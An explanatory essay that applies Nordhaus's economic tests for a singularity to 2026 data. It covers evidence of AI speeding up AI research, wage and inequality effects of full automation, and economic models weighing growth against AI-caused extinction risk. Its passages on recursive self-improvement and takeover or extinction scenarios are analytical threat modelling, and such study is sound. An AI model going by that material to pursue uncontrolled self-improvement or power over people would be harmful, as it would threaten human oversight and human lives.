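If machines were about to take over most of the economy, some economic statistics should already be changing. Nordhaus identified which ones to watch in a paper he first circulated in 2015 and published in 2021. He concluded that the singularity "is not near", but most of his data end around 2015, long before the current generation of AI.

### When does cheap computing take over?

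The two inputs in Nordhaus's model are labour, which grows slowly or not at all, and "information capital" (computers and software), which improves quickly. The outcome depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between them.

When computing gets cheaper, firms use more of it. If σ is above 1, the extra use outweighs the fall in price, so firms spend a growing share of their money on computing. The fast-growing input then counts for more and more in total growth, and higher output pays for still more computers. If σ is below 1, computing's share of spending shrinks, and slow-growing labour sets the pace. The formula is

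capital's income / labour's income = constant × (effective capital / labour)^((σ − 1)/σ)

"Effective" capital counts one machine as two if it is twice as good. The table shows capital's share of income, assuming that share starts at 40%.

| Effective capital per worker | σ = 0.8 | σ = 1 | σ = 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 10 | 27% | 40% | 51% |
| 100 | 17% | 40% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 11% | 40% | 73% |
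| 10,000 | 6% | 40% | 81% |

Nordhaus simulated an economy with σ at 1.25, a fixed number of workers, and capital that improves by 10% a year. Growth passes 20% a year when capital's share of income reaches about 80%, and exceeds the range of his chart after about 70 years. Innovation never speeds up, so growth accelerates only because capital, the input that is improving, accounts for a rising share of income.

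He also considered whether consumers might produce a similar effect by shifting their spending towards goods that get cheaper. Across 89 categories of American consumer spending from 1929 to 2012, those with the fastest price falls tended to lose a little of their share of spending, which slowed total growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year. Information technology was a partial exception, since its prices fell steadily while its share rose. But even a strong shift towards cheaper goods could only raise growth to the rate of the fastest-growing industries, so it could not cause a singularity.

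### Nordhaus's six tests

| What to measure | Sign of an approaching singularity | What Nordhaus found |
|---|---|---|
| Substitution between capital and labour | σ above 1 | Ambiguous: σ is close to 1 |
| Productivity growth | Rising | No: it peaked in the 1950s and was 1.0% a year in 2000–2014 |
| Capital's share of income | Rising towards 100% | Yes, but it would reach 80% only in about 2100 |
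| Capital relative to output | Rising ever faster | No: it had fallen slowly since 1960 |
| Information capital's share of all capital | Rising towards 100% | Yes, but 80% was more than a century away |
| Productivity outside the IT industries | Speeding up | No |

The last test checks whether official figures were missing a boom in productivity, as some people in Silicon Valley argued. If computers were improving faster than the figures showed, the industries that use them should have appeared to become more productive for no visible reason, but they did not.

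### The same tests in 2026

The best update is the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity*, which follows 12 indicators, including versions of three of Nordhaus's. As of July 2026, it found "no decisive evidence of transformation". The table combines its results with later official data.

| | Nordhaus | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity growth | Slowing | Faster than in the 2010s |
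| Capital's share of income | Rising slowly | Highest on record |
| Computing equipment's share of capital | Falling in the latest years | Back to its level of the early 2000s |
| Software and research as a share of capital | Rising | Still rising |

The first and third signs have changed. Output per hour in American business outside farming has grown by 2.2% a year since late 2019, up from 1.5% a year from 2007 to 2019, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026), which reports official data from 5 November. At the new rate, productivity doubles in 32 years instead of 47. This is a real improvement, but a similar revival in the late 1990s faded within a decade. The 3.6% in the headline is one quarter's growth expressed as an annual rate, while growth over the year to the third quarter was 2.1%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business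 productivity up 2.1 percent*.

Workers received 53.0% of output in the third quarter, the lowest share since records began in 1947. By Nordhaus's definition, the other 47% went to capital. The quarterly figures are not very precise. In September, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) put labour's share for the second quarter at 52.8%, which it must since have revised upwards if 53.0% is the record low.

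The capital share is at a record 47%, only slightly above the roughly 45% that Nordhaus's extrapolation to 80% in 2100 implies for today. At the pace he used, it would take another 70 years to reach 80%. The rise began well before modern AI, and Nordhaus warned that nobody fully understood its causes.

The change in computing equipment is more interesting because its share, measured at current prices, rises only if firms add computing power faster than its price falls relative to other equipment, as Nordhaus's model requires. But the share was just as high in the early 2000s, after the dot-com boom, and then fell. Firms may also be buying computers because they expect large returns that never arrive.

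The Stanford Digital Economy Lab rates two of its indicators as strong evidence of transformation: capital's share of income, and the share of software and research in business capital. It rates four others as mild and six as neutral. However, the method compares each indicator with its level in 2010, so an indicator can be rated "strong" just for continuing an old upward trend at the same pace.

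The lab also tests more directly whether machines are starting to make machines without people. It calculates how much of each dollar spent on electronics goes to the owners of capital across the whole supply chain. If machines did everything, from mining to final assembly, the owners would receive the whole dollar. Their share has been flat or slightly falling. Electricity generation is growing a little faster than usual, but total energy use is not.

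The lab left out Nordhaus's test of capital relative to output because it is unclear which way the ratio should move. The ratio would rise if firms built a great deal of capital before output took off, but it would fall once machines were producing more machines, because each would then yield much more output.

### Is AI progress speeding up?

Economic data may be slow to show a change that starts inside AI companies. In November 2026, OpenAI published its models' log-perplexity scores in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Log-perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next small piece of text or code, so lower is better. GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, while OpenAI's recent models score below 0.8. A model that scores 0.99 typically gives the correct next piece a probability of about 37%, and one that scores 0.8 gives it about 45%.

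In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), Cotra, Denain and Cunningham of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, fitted two straight lines to the scores of OpenAI's models. The score fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 to February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

The slow period makes this jump look larger than it is. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-5.2 scored about the same as GPT-4, which came out almost three years earlier. OpenAI's progress in between came mostly from later stages of training, which this score does not measure. From GPT-3.5 in 2022 to GPT-4 in March 2023, the score fell by 0.08 in about a year or less, at least half the 2026 pace.

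The jump also doesn't show that AI is speeding up its own development. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong argues that OpenAI failed to scale up this stage of training for two years, then applied two years of ordinary human research at once. OpenAI similarly credits mainly long-term research and investment in computing, and automation only in part, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. Ord suspects that the shape of the curve may be an artefact of measurement.

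Anthropic published its own curve on 4 December. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that such scores don't cover reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn to solve science problems and write code.

Broader measures of AI capability also show acceleration. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves, including straight lines and hyperbolas, to four such measures and checked how well each curve predicted data left out of the fitting. Three of the four measures gave strong evidence of acceleration. The cause was a new kind of model that reasons step by step, so this could be a one-off gain.

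The best evidence for a feedback loop comes from METR's investigation of Anthropic, which Mowshowitz describes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR estimated that Anthropic's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the increase, probably, to AI doing AI research. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration, though Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks from the public version.

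Activity can grow faster than progress. Anthropic reported that its contributors were adding eight times as much code per day as before AI. Thomas Kwa of METR calculates that this plausibly makes individual researchers a little more than twice as productive, according to METR's *Notes*. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses internal OpenAI data to argue that benchmarks exaggerate what AI can do in messy real work. Between June and October 2026, the length of real research tasks that OpenAI's models could complete with 80% success grew much more slowly than benchmark-based forecasts had implied.

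The most striking results are in mathematics. In November 2026, Anthropic's model Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. They wrote the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and Anthropic has since used Claude to shorten it from 17.4 million lines to 76,000 (Mowshowitz, *AI #196*). In September, an OpenAI system had proved that the equations of fluid flow can break down in finite time when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. OpenAI then released 722 mathematical manuscripts in October and withdrew three the next day because of a sign error (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026, *The Singularity Has a Distribution*).

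### From AI research to the whole economy

These proofs show that AI can produce new ideas, which matters because some economists doubted that machines could do more than routine work. They are much weaker evidence about GDP, because people don't buy proofs and mathematics suits AI unusually well. A computer can check a proof, so a model can make thousands of failed attempts at little cost, and the work needs no laboratory, factory or permit.

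Progress in AI research can affect the rest of the economy in two main ways. Better models can do more of the work that firms now pay people to do, which would raise productivity and lower labour's share of income. The prospect of profits can also lead companies to build more chips, data centres and power stations. So far the second effect is easier to see in the data than the first. If AI speeds up AI research but can't do most other jobs, the work it can't do will still limit growth.

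Nordhaus explains why automating most of a job is different from automating all of it. When an airline replaces two pilots with one, output per pilot doubles. When it automates the last pilot's work, output per pilot becomes infinite. Data from partial automation might therefore be a poor guide to the effects of full automation.

### Would the data give any warning?

A commenter in an online discussion of Nordhaus's paper objects that his tests could miss an approaching singularity. If AI starts to improve itself once it crosses some threshold, economic data from before then will show no sign of the change.

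Simple arithmetic supports part of this objection. Suppose a new industry makes up 0.1% of the economy and doubles every year, while everything else grows by 2%. The whole economy grows by 2.1% in the first year and 2.7% in the fourth, both unremarkable rates. Growth reaches 7% in the seventh year and 31% in the tenth, so national statistics would give a few years' warning at most.

OpenAI's experience with mathematics suggests that thresholds exist. OpenAI had been giving its models open problems for more than a year. After it upgraded to a model that scored about 0.76, the new model began answering long-standing questions one after another. The score had not indicated that this would happen.

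Nordhaus expected the approach of a singularity to "flash warning signals", but in his model computers take over gradually. His tests are therefore good evidence against a gradual takeover that is already far advanced, but weak evidence against a sudden one. Ordinary data don't support a sudden takeover either, since nothing unusual would be expected until the last moment, so the case for one has to come from evidence about AI itself.

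### How much data would it take?

Even a perfect record of AI progress might take a while to reveal acceleration. Li and colleagues imagine an observer who sees every useful improvement as it arrives. Under exponential growth, improvements of equal percentage size arrive at a constant average rate. Under accelerating growth, each improvement makes the next arrive slightly sooner. Because chance also affects the gaps, the observer needs roughly

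n = (12 × z²)^(1/3) / ℓ^(2/3)

improvements to tell the two apart. Here ℓ is the rise in the logarithm of the arrival rate after each improvement, and z is 1.645 if the observer accepts a 5% chance of error either way. If ℓ is eight times smaller, the observer needs four times as many improvements.

The table applies this formula to the paper's example values, with AI capability at first doubling about every 4.5 months. These are illustrations, not forecasts.

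| Size of each improvement | Improvements needed | Average time to observe them | Average time left before infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 129 | 7 months | 10 months |
| 10% | 29 | 11 months | 6 months |
| 100% | 8 | 17 months | 2 months |

If progress comes in a few big jumps, the observer would learn only near the end that it was accelerating. Real observers do worse because they see product releases and test scores instead of the improvements themselves, and they don't know the starting rate or ℓ. OpenAI's published curve has only 13 models.

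Acceleration would take much longer to detect in GDP. Suppose growth starts at 2% a year and follows Roodman's hyperbola, while booms and recessions typically move it by two percentage points. By the same reasoning, economists would need about 45 years of data to distinguish this path from steady 2% growth. By then growth would be about 4% a year, and the hyperbola would reach infinity after another 45 years. A decade of GDP data without a clear acceleration therefore rules out only a fast one.

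Li and colleagues also prove that uncertainty about the date doesn't shrink relative to the time left. With ten years left on average, an observer might be unsure by several years, and with ten months left, by several months. If every improvement takes some fixed time to come into use, however short, capability never reaches infinity in their model, but it still grows double exponentially, so the difference would matter little in practice.

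### What do interest rates say about expectations?

Interest rates offer a way round the delay in economic data because they depend on what people expect. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, so borrowers have to offer them more. Using the curvature of utility, γ, and the rate at which people discount the future, ρ, economists write this as

real interest rate = ρ + γ × expected growth in consumption

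Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2025) develop this argument for AI. With ρ at 1% and γ at 1, steady growth of 2% gives a real interest rate of 3%. If everyone were sure that growth would jump to 30% in five years, the rate on a ten-year bond would be 17%. Expected growth should also raise interest rates because firms would compete to borrow money for very profitable machines.

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab measures real interest rates using ten-year inflation-protected US government bonds. It finds that these rates are elevated but "not decisively outside of the historical distribution", and counts this as mild evidence of transformation. Investors as a group clearly don't treat explosive growth within ten years as nearly certain.

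Investors may still think the jump is possible. In the same example, a 10% chance of it would raise the ten-year rate only from 3% to 3.8%, and heavy government borrowing could easily do the same. A 50% chance would raise the rate to 7.7%, which would be hard to miss. The test also depends on savers expecting to share in the growth. Workers who feared that AI would take their jobs might save more, which would push interest rates down. Investors can also be wrong, particularly about something that has never happened.

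Interest rates could rise whether investors expected great wealth or a catastrophe, because people who expected AI to kill them within ten years would also have little reason to save.

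## If output exploded, would people be better off?

An explosion in output could leave most people poorer, because total wages depend on labour's share of output as well as its size. Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year and workers receive 60 of them, which is close to the American share of 57% in 2023, according to the think tank ITIF (2026). If output then rises tenfold while labour's share falls to 5%, total wages fall from 60 to 50, while capital's income rises from 40 to 950.

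The effect on people's lives depends on who owns the capital. The table shows an extreme case with ten people. Nine live on wages and own no capital, and the tenth owns all of it and doesn't work. In the last column, the government taxes capital income at 10% and divides the money equally among all ten.

| | Before | After | After, with the tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
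| Total wages | 60 | 50 | 50 |
| Income of each worker | 6.7 | 5.6 | 15.1 |
| Income of the owner | 40 | 950 | 864.5 |

With the tax, each worker is more than twice as rich as before. If the ten people had owned equal shares of the capital from the start, their average income would have risen tenfold with no tax.

Diminishing marginal utility makes the difference larger. If utility is logarithmic and people consume their incomes, average utility rises by 0.15 without the tax and by 1.04 with it, compared with 2.30 if everyone's income grew tenfold. If γ is 2, average utility falls without the tax, because the workers lose more welfare than the owner gains from an extra 910 units.

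Restoring old wages may be too modest a goal, since wages would probably have grown without AI. Marginal Revolution's *How Much Redistribution Will AI Require?* (2026) therefore compares workers' incomes with what they would earn if GDP per person grew by 2% a year and labour kept 60% of it. After ten years of 10% growth, workers as a group would be worse off than in that scenario only if labour's share fell below 28%. If it fell to 22.9%, a transfer of 5.3% of GDP would make up the difference. By comparison, American federal payroll taxes raise about 6% of GDP.

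In the tenfold example, output growing at 10% a year would take 24 years to increase tenfold. Wages would otherwise have reached about 97 by then, and closing the gap to that level would take 4.7% of output. These totals don't show the large losses in particular occupations, as Marginal Revolution acknowledges.

### Why wages might rise or fall

Economists agree much more about labour's share of income after full automation than about wages. In nearly all the cases Trammell and Korinek review, the share falls towards zero. Wages depend on how closely machines can replace people and on whether both compete for scarce natural resources.

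Trammell and Korinek compare robots to immigrants. If the newcomers have the same mix of skills as everyone else, wages return to their old level once the economy has built enough equipment for the larger workforce. If their skills differ, people can specialise in what they do relatively well, and total wages rise, although workers in the jobs that suit robots best may lose. But robots and people also need land and minerals, which become scarcer as the number of robots grows. The table assumes that new technology improves machines and not people.

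| How well machines replace people | Wages without a resource constraint | Wages with one |
|---|---|---|
| Closely but imperfectly | Rise rapidly | May rise or fall |
| Perfectly | Stagnate | Fall towards zero |

Wages can also fall without any shortage of resources, because workers' productivity depends partly on their equipment. As robots improve, investors earn more by building robots than by building tools for people, so each worker has less equipment. Suppose a third of income in the industries that still employ people goes to the owners of equipment. In one of Trammell and Korinek's models, wages then fall unless the technology that makes those workers productive improves more than half as fast as the robots.

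Restrepo (2025) reaches a more reassuring result in *We Won't be Missed*, which assumes that AI could do any job with enough computing power. If replacing an accountant for an hour takes $40 worth of computing, no firm will pay an accountant more than $40 an hour. If human work is counted as the computing power needed to replace it, labour's share of income can't exceed human work's share of all computing power. Labour's share would therefore fall to 5% or less once machines had 19 times the computing power needed to replace everyone.

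Yet Restrepo proves that total wages would be at least as high as before AI. If a small group of workers left to form a zone without AI, they would produce as much as they used to. They would gain by leaving if the AI economy paid them less than that, so competition has to keep their wages at least that high. In a version of the model where AI also does research, his equations imply that wages keep growing as technology improves, though more slowly than output.

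Wages fall in the tenfold example, so it must break one of Restrepo's assumptions. The weakest is that labour and computing power are the only scarce inputs. People in the zone would also need land and energy, and would have to outbid the AI economy for them. Restrepo accepts that his proof fails in that case, but replies that AI would help expand the supply of both, and that the sum of wages and income from scarce resources would still rise. A rise in that sum would help only workers who owned some of the resources.

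Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, think the benefit to workers is "much less assured". They point out that Restrepo starts from an economy with no automation, while today's is already partly automated. They also cite evidence that wages fall when machines take over the most expert part of a job.

Wages during the transition to full automation could also be a poor guide to wages afterward. In a simulation that Trammell and Korinek describe, wages rise because people concentrate on the few tasks that machines can't do, then fall when machines learn those as well. Restrepo finds that the change would be gradual if computing power were scarce. If it were plentiful, people in some jobs might earn a large premium until an AI system learned to do their work.

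### Would cheap goods make up for lost wages?

Optimists argue that automation makes goods so cheap that nearly everyone gains. AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* observes that computers perform a huge number of tasks, yet households spend much more on restaurant meals than on computers and software. Farm machinery replaced most of the jobs that once existed, and labour continued to thrive. As machine-made goods get cheaper, people spend more on things that still need human work. Medicine could also become more widely available, since a drug that was expensive to discover is often cheap to copy.

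This argument works as long as people can still do something valuable that machines can't. Under full automation, the remaining jobs would be those where customers want a human being, such as childcare, sport and religious services, and these jobs might last. Trammell and Korinek note that people still spend a good deal on horses and sailboats, long after engines replaced them. But even if workers could buy more machines and medicines because prices fell, they might still be unable to afford land near other people.

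### Who would own the machines?

In the past, wealthy people who built more machines also raised wages, because the machines needed workers. Trammell and Patel (2025) argue in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that full automation would end this effect and that nearly all income would go to people who already owned capital.

About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, and 42% owned no shares in 2022. Housing makes up about half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans, but a family home in Kansas City is of little use for making robots. If everyone held the same mix of assets, the American income Gini would rise from 0.42 to 0.75, the present Gini for wealth. Because shares are much more concentrated than other wealth, Trammell and Patel suggest it could reach about 0.95. The highest income Gini on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

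Inequality could then keep growing, since the rich save more and have access to private investments that others don't. Poor countries would lose their main way of catching up, which is to import equipment and techniques that make their workers more productive. The recent fall in inequality between countries depended on those imports.

*Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* replies that labour's share would vanish only under extreme assumptions. Either machines must be able to replace people perfectly at every task, or the return on capital must stay high enough to keep people saving, however much capital they already have. If returns fell far enough, investment would slow and labour would keep some of its share. This is a fair objection to the claim that the share would reach exactly zero, but in the tenfold example wages fall whenever labour's share drops below 6%.

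### Would the owners share the gains?

One reason for pessimism is that past gains may have spread because owners needed workers, who could strike for better pay and the vote. If machines did all the work, strikes would be useless, and a government with a robot army wouldn't need its citizens to fight for it.

Trammell and Patel reply that sharing could become easier while democracy lasts. Governments would no longer have to let people keep most of their earnings to encourage hard work, and voters tend to see inherited wealth as less deserved than wages. They add that people can gain power from being able to destroy things as well as produce them, and that AI may spread the ability to destroy widely. This is a poor foundation for democracy, because people who can threaten their government with engineered viruses can also use them to kill one another.

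Retired people are a better example of people keeping political influence when employers don't need their work. Many countries pay them generous pensions, partly because they vote. But those countries still depend on other citizens' work, so pensions don't show that voters would keep their influence if nobody's work were needed.

In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) blame the economic system more than the technology. They propose a wealth tax, a basic income and treating AI as a commons, and they want rich countries to stop pursuing GDP growth. But sharing the gains doesn't require giving up growth. In the tenfold example, a small transfer is enough only because output has grown so much. Restrepo suggests either a universal income or treating computing power as a public resource.

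Raising the money for redistribution could be hard. Korinek and Lockwood (2026) warn that today's taxes fall mainly on labour income, which would shrink just as the need for redistribution grew. Capital is also easier to move than people. Trammell and Patel estimate that an investor who put all new investment into a low-tax country would take about a decade to have twice as much there as in a high-tax one at a 5% return, but no more than a year at a 100% return.

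Nobody can move land abroad, but natural resources earn no more than about 5% of income, which limits what a tax on them can raise. Even the full 5% would just cover the 4.7% transfer in the tenfold example, and inequality would remain extreme. According to *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (Jackson and Kanik, 2026), the right policy also depends on whether AI companies compete. The paper finds that a monopolist would restrict the use of AI, which would slow its effects.

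### How much risk of extinction is faster growth worth?

People can share the gains only if they survive, and some researchers fear that AI powerful enough to transform the economy could also kill everyone. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) examines how much of this risk would be worth taking for faster growth. In Jones's first model, AI raises consumption by 10% a year, and each year of using it carries a 1% risk of extinction. He made up the risk figures to illustrate the trade-off.

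Jones values a year of American life at about six times a year's consumption. A 1% risk of extinction is therefore as bad as losing 6% of consumption, and AI adds 10%, so using it is worthwhile. As people get richer, life becomes more valuable relative to consumption. They should stop using AI when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, because a 1% risk is then as bad as losing the 10% that AI adds.

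| Curvature of utility | Years of using AI | Final consumption | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 1 (logarithmic) | 40 | 55 times | 33% |
| γ = 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times | 4% |
| γ = 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times | 2% |

With logarithmic utility, a one-in-three chance of extinction is worth taking to become 55 times as rich. But if the risk is 2% a year, it costs 12% of consumption from the start, and people shouldn't use the AI at all, whichever curvature of utility is right.

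The trade-off also gets worse if AI's dangers arrive before the growth does. In his 2026 essay, Jones argues that weak links may delay the benefits of AI but bring forward its risks, because someone could do enormous harm by damaging a single link. If AI added only 3% a year to consumption at first, a 1% risk would outweigh the benefit two to one.

### Why longer life changes the answer

In his second model, Jones makes the risk a single gamble at the start. If people survive, they get either 10% growth for ever or infinite consumption immediately. In some cases, AI also halves the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, which doubles life expectancy in the model from 100 to 200 years. The table shows the largest risk worth accepting.

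| What people get if they survive | γ = 1.01 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% growth | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Infinite consumption | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| 10% growth and half the death rate | 57% | 29% | 26.5% |
| Infinite consumption and half the death rate | 95% | 30% | 27% |

When γ is 2, a year of life today has a utility of 6, and no amount of consumption can raise it above 7. Infinite wealth would therefore make each year only a sixth better, and ordinary growth would eventually provide much of that anyway. The value of extra years has no such ceiling, because a second century of life can be as good as the first.

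The size of the effect comes from how Jones discounts the future. He uses a rate of 2% a year, half of which accounts for deaths. Halving the death rate lowers the discount rate to 1.5%, which makes a future of constant utility worth a third more. A 75% chance of that future is worth as much as the original future for certain, so longer life alone would justify a risk of up to 25%.

However, the model assumes that people face the same risk of death at every age. Under Gompertz's law, halving that risk would make lives only about a tenth longer. In Jones's example with no discounting, doubling life expectancy justifies a 50% risk of extinction. By the same arithmetic, making life a tenth longer justifies only a 9% risk. The high figures therefore depend on AI slowing ageing.

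Jones also treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people. Many would disagree, because extinction also prevents future generations from existing. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, find that society should pay a great deal to reduce even a small risk of extinction, and that if the risk can't fall to zero, it might be better not to build such AI. When they remove the ceiling on utility, the gains can outweigh the risk, but spending heavily on safety is still worthwhile.

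Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, makes the strongest medical case for building superintelligence. He counts only people alive today, who have about 40 years left on average. If AI kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, they could expect another 1,400 years. Building it would then raise their average life expectancy unless the risk of extinction was above 97%. If medicine added only 20 years, that threshold would be 33%. With the full 1,400 years but a 3% yearly discount on the future, the threshold would be about 44%.

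The mathematician Haggstrom calls such arguments for rushing ahead "abhorrent" in present circumstances. The average can also be high even when the gamble is terrible. At a 97% risk, everyone almost certainly dies, and the average is high only because of a small chance that everyone lives for centuries.

Bostrom doesn't recommend launching AI whenever the risk is below 97%, because waiting may make it safer. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to develop AI quickly and then pause briefly before using it fully. About 170,000 people die every day, so if AI could prevent nearly all deaths, a year's delay would let about 62 million people die, or 0.75% of humanity. Even counting only people alive today, the delay would save lives on average if it reduced the risk of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points.
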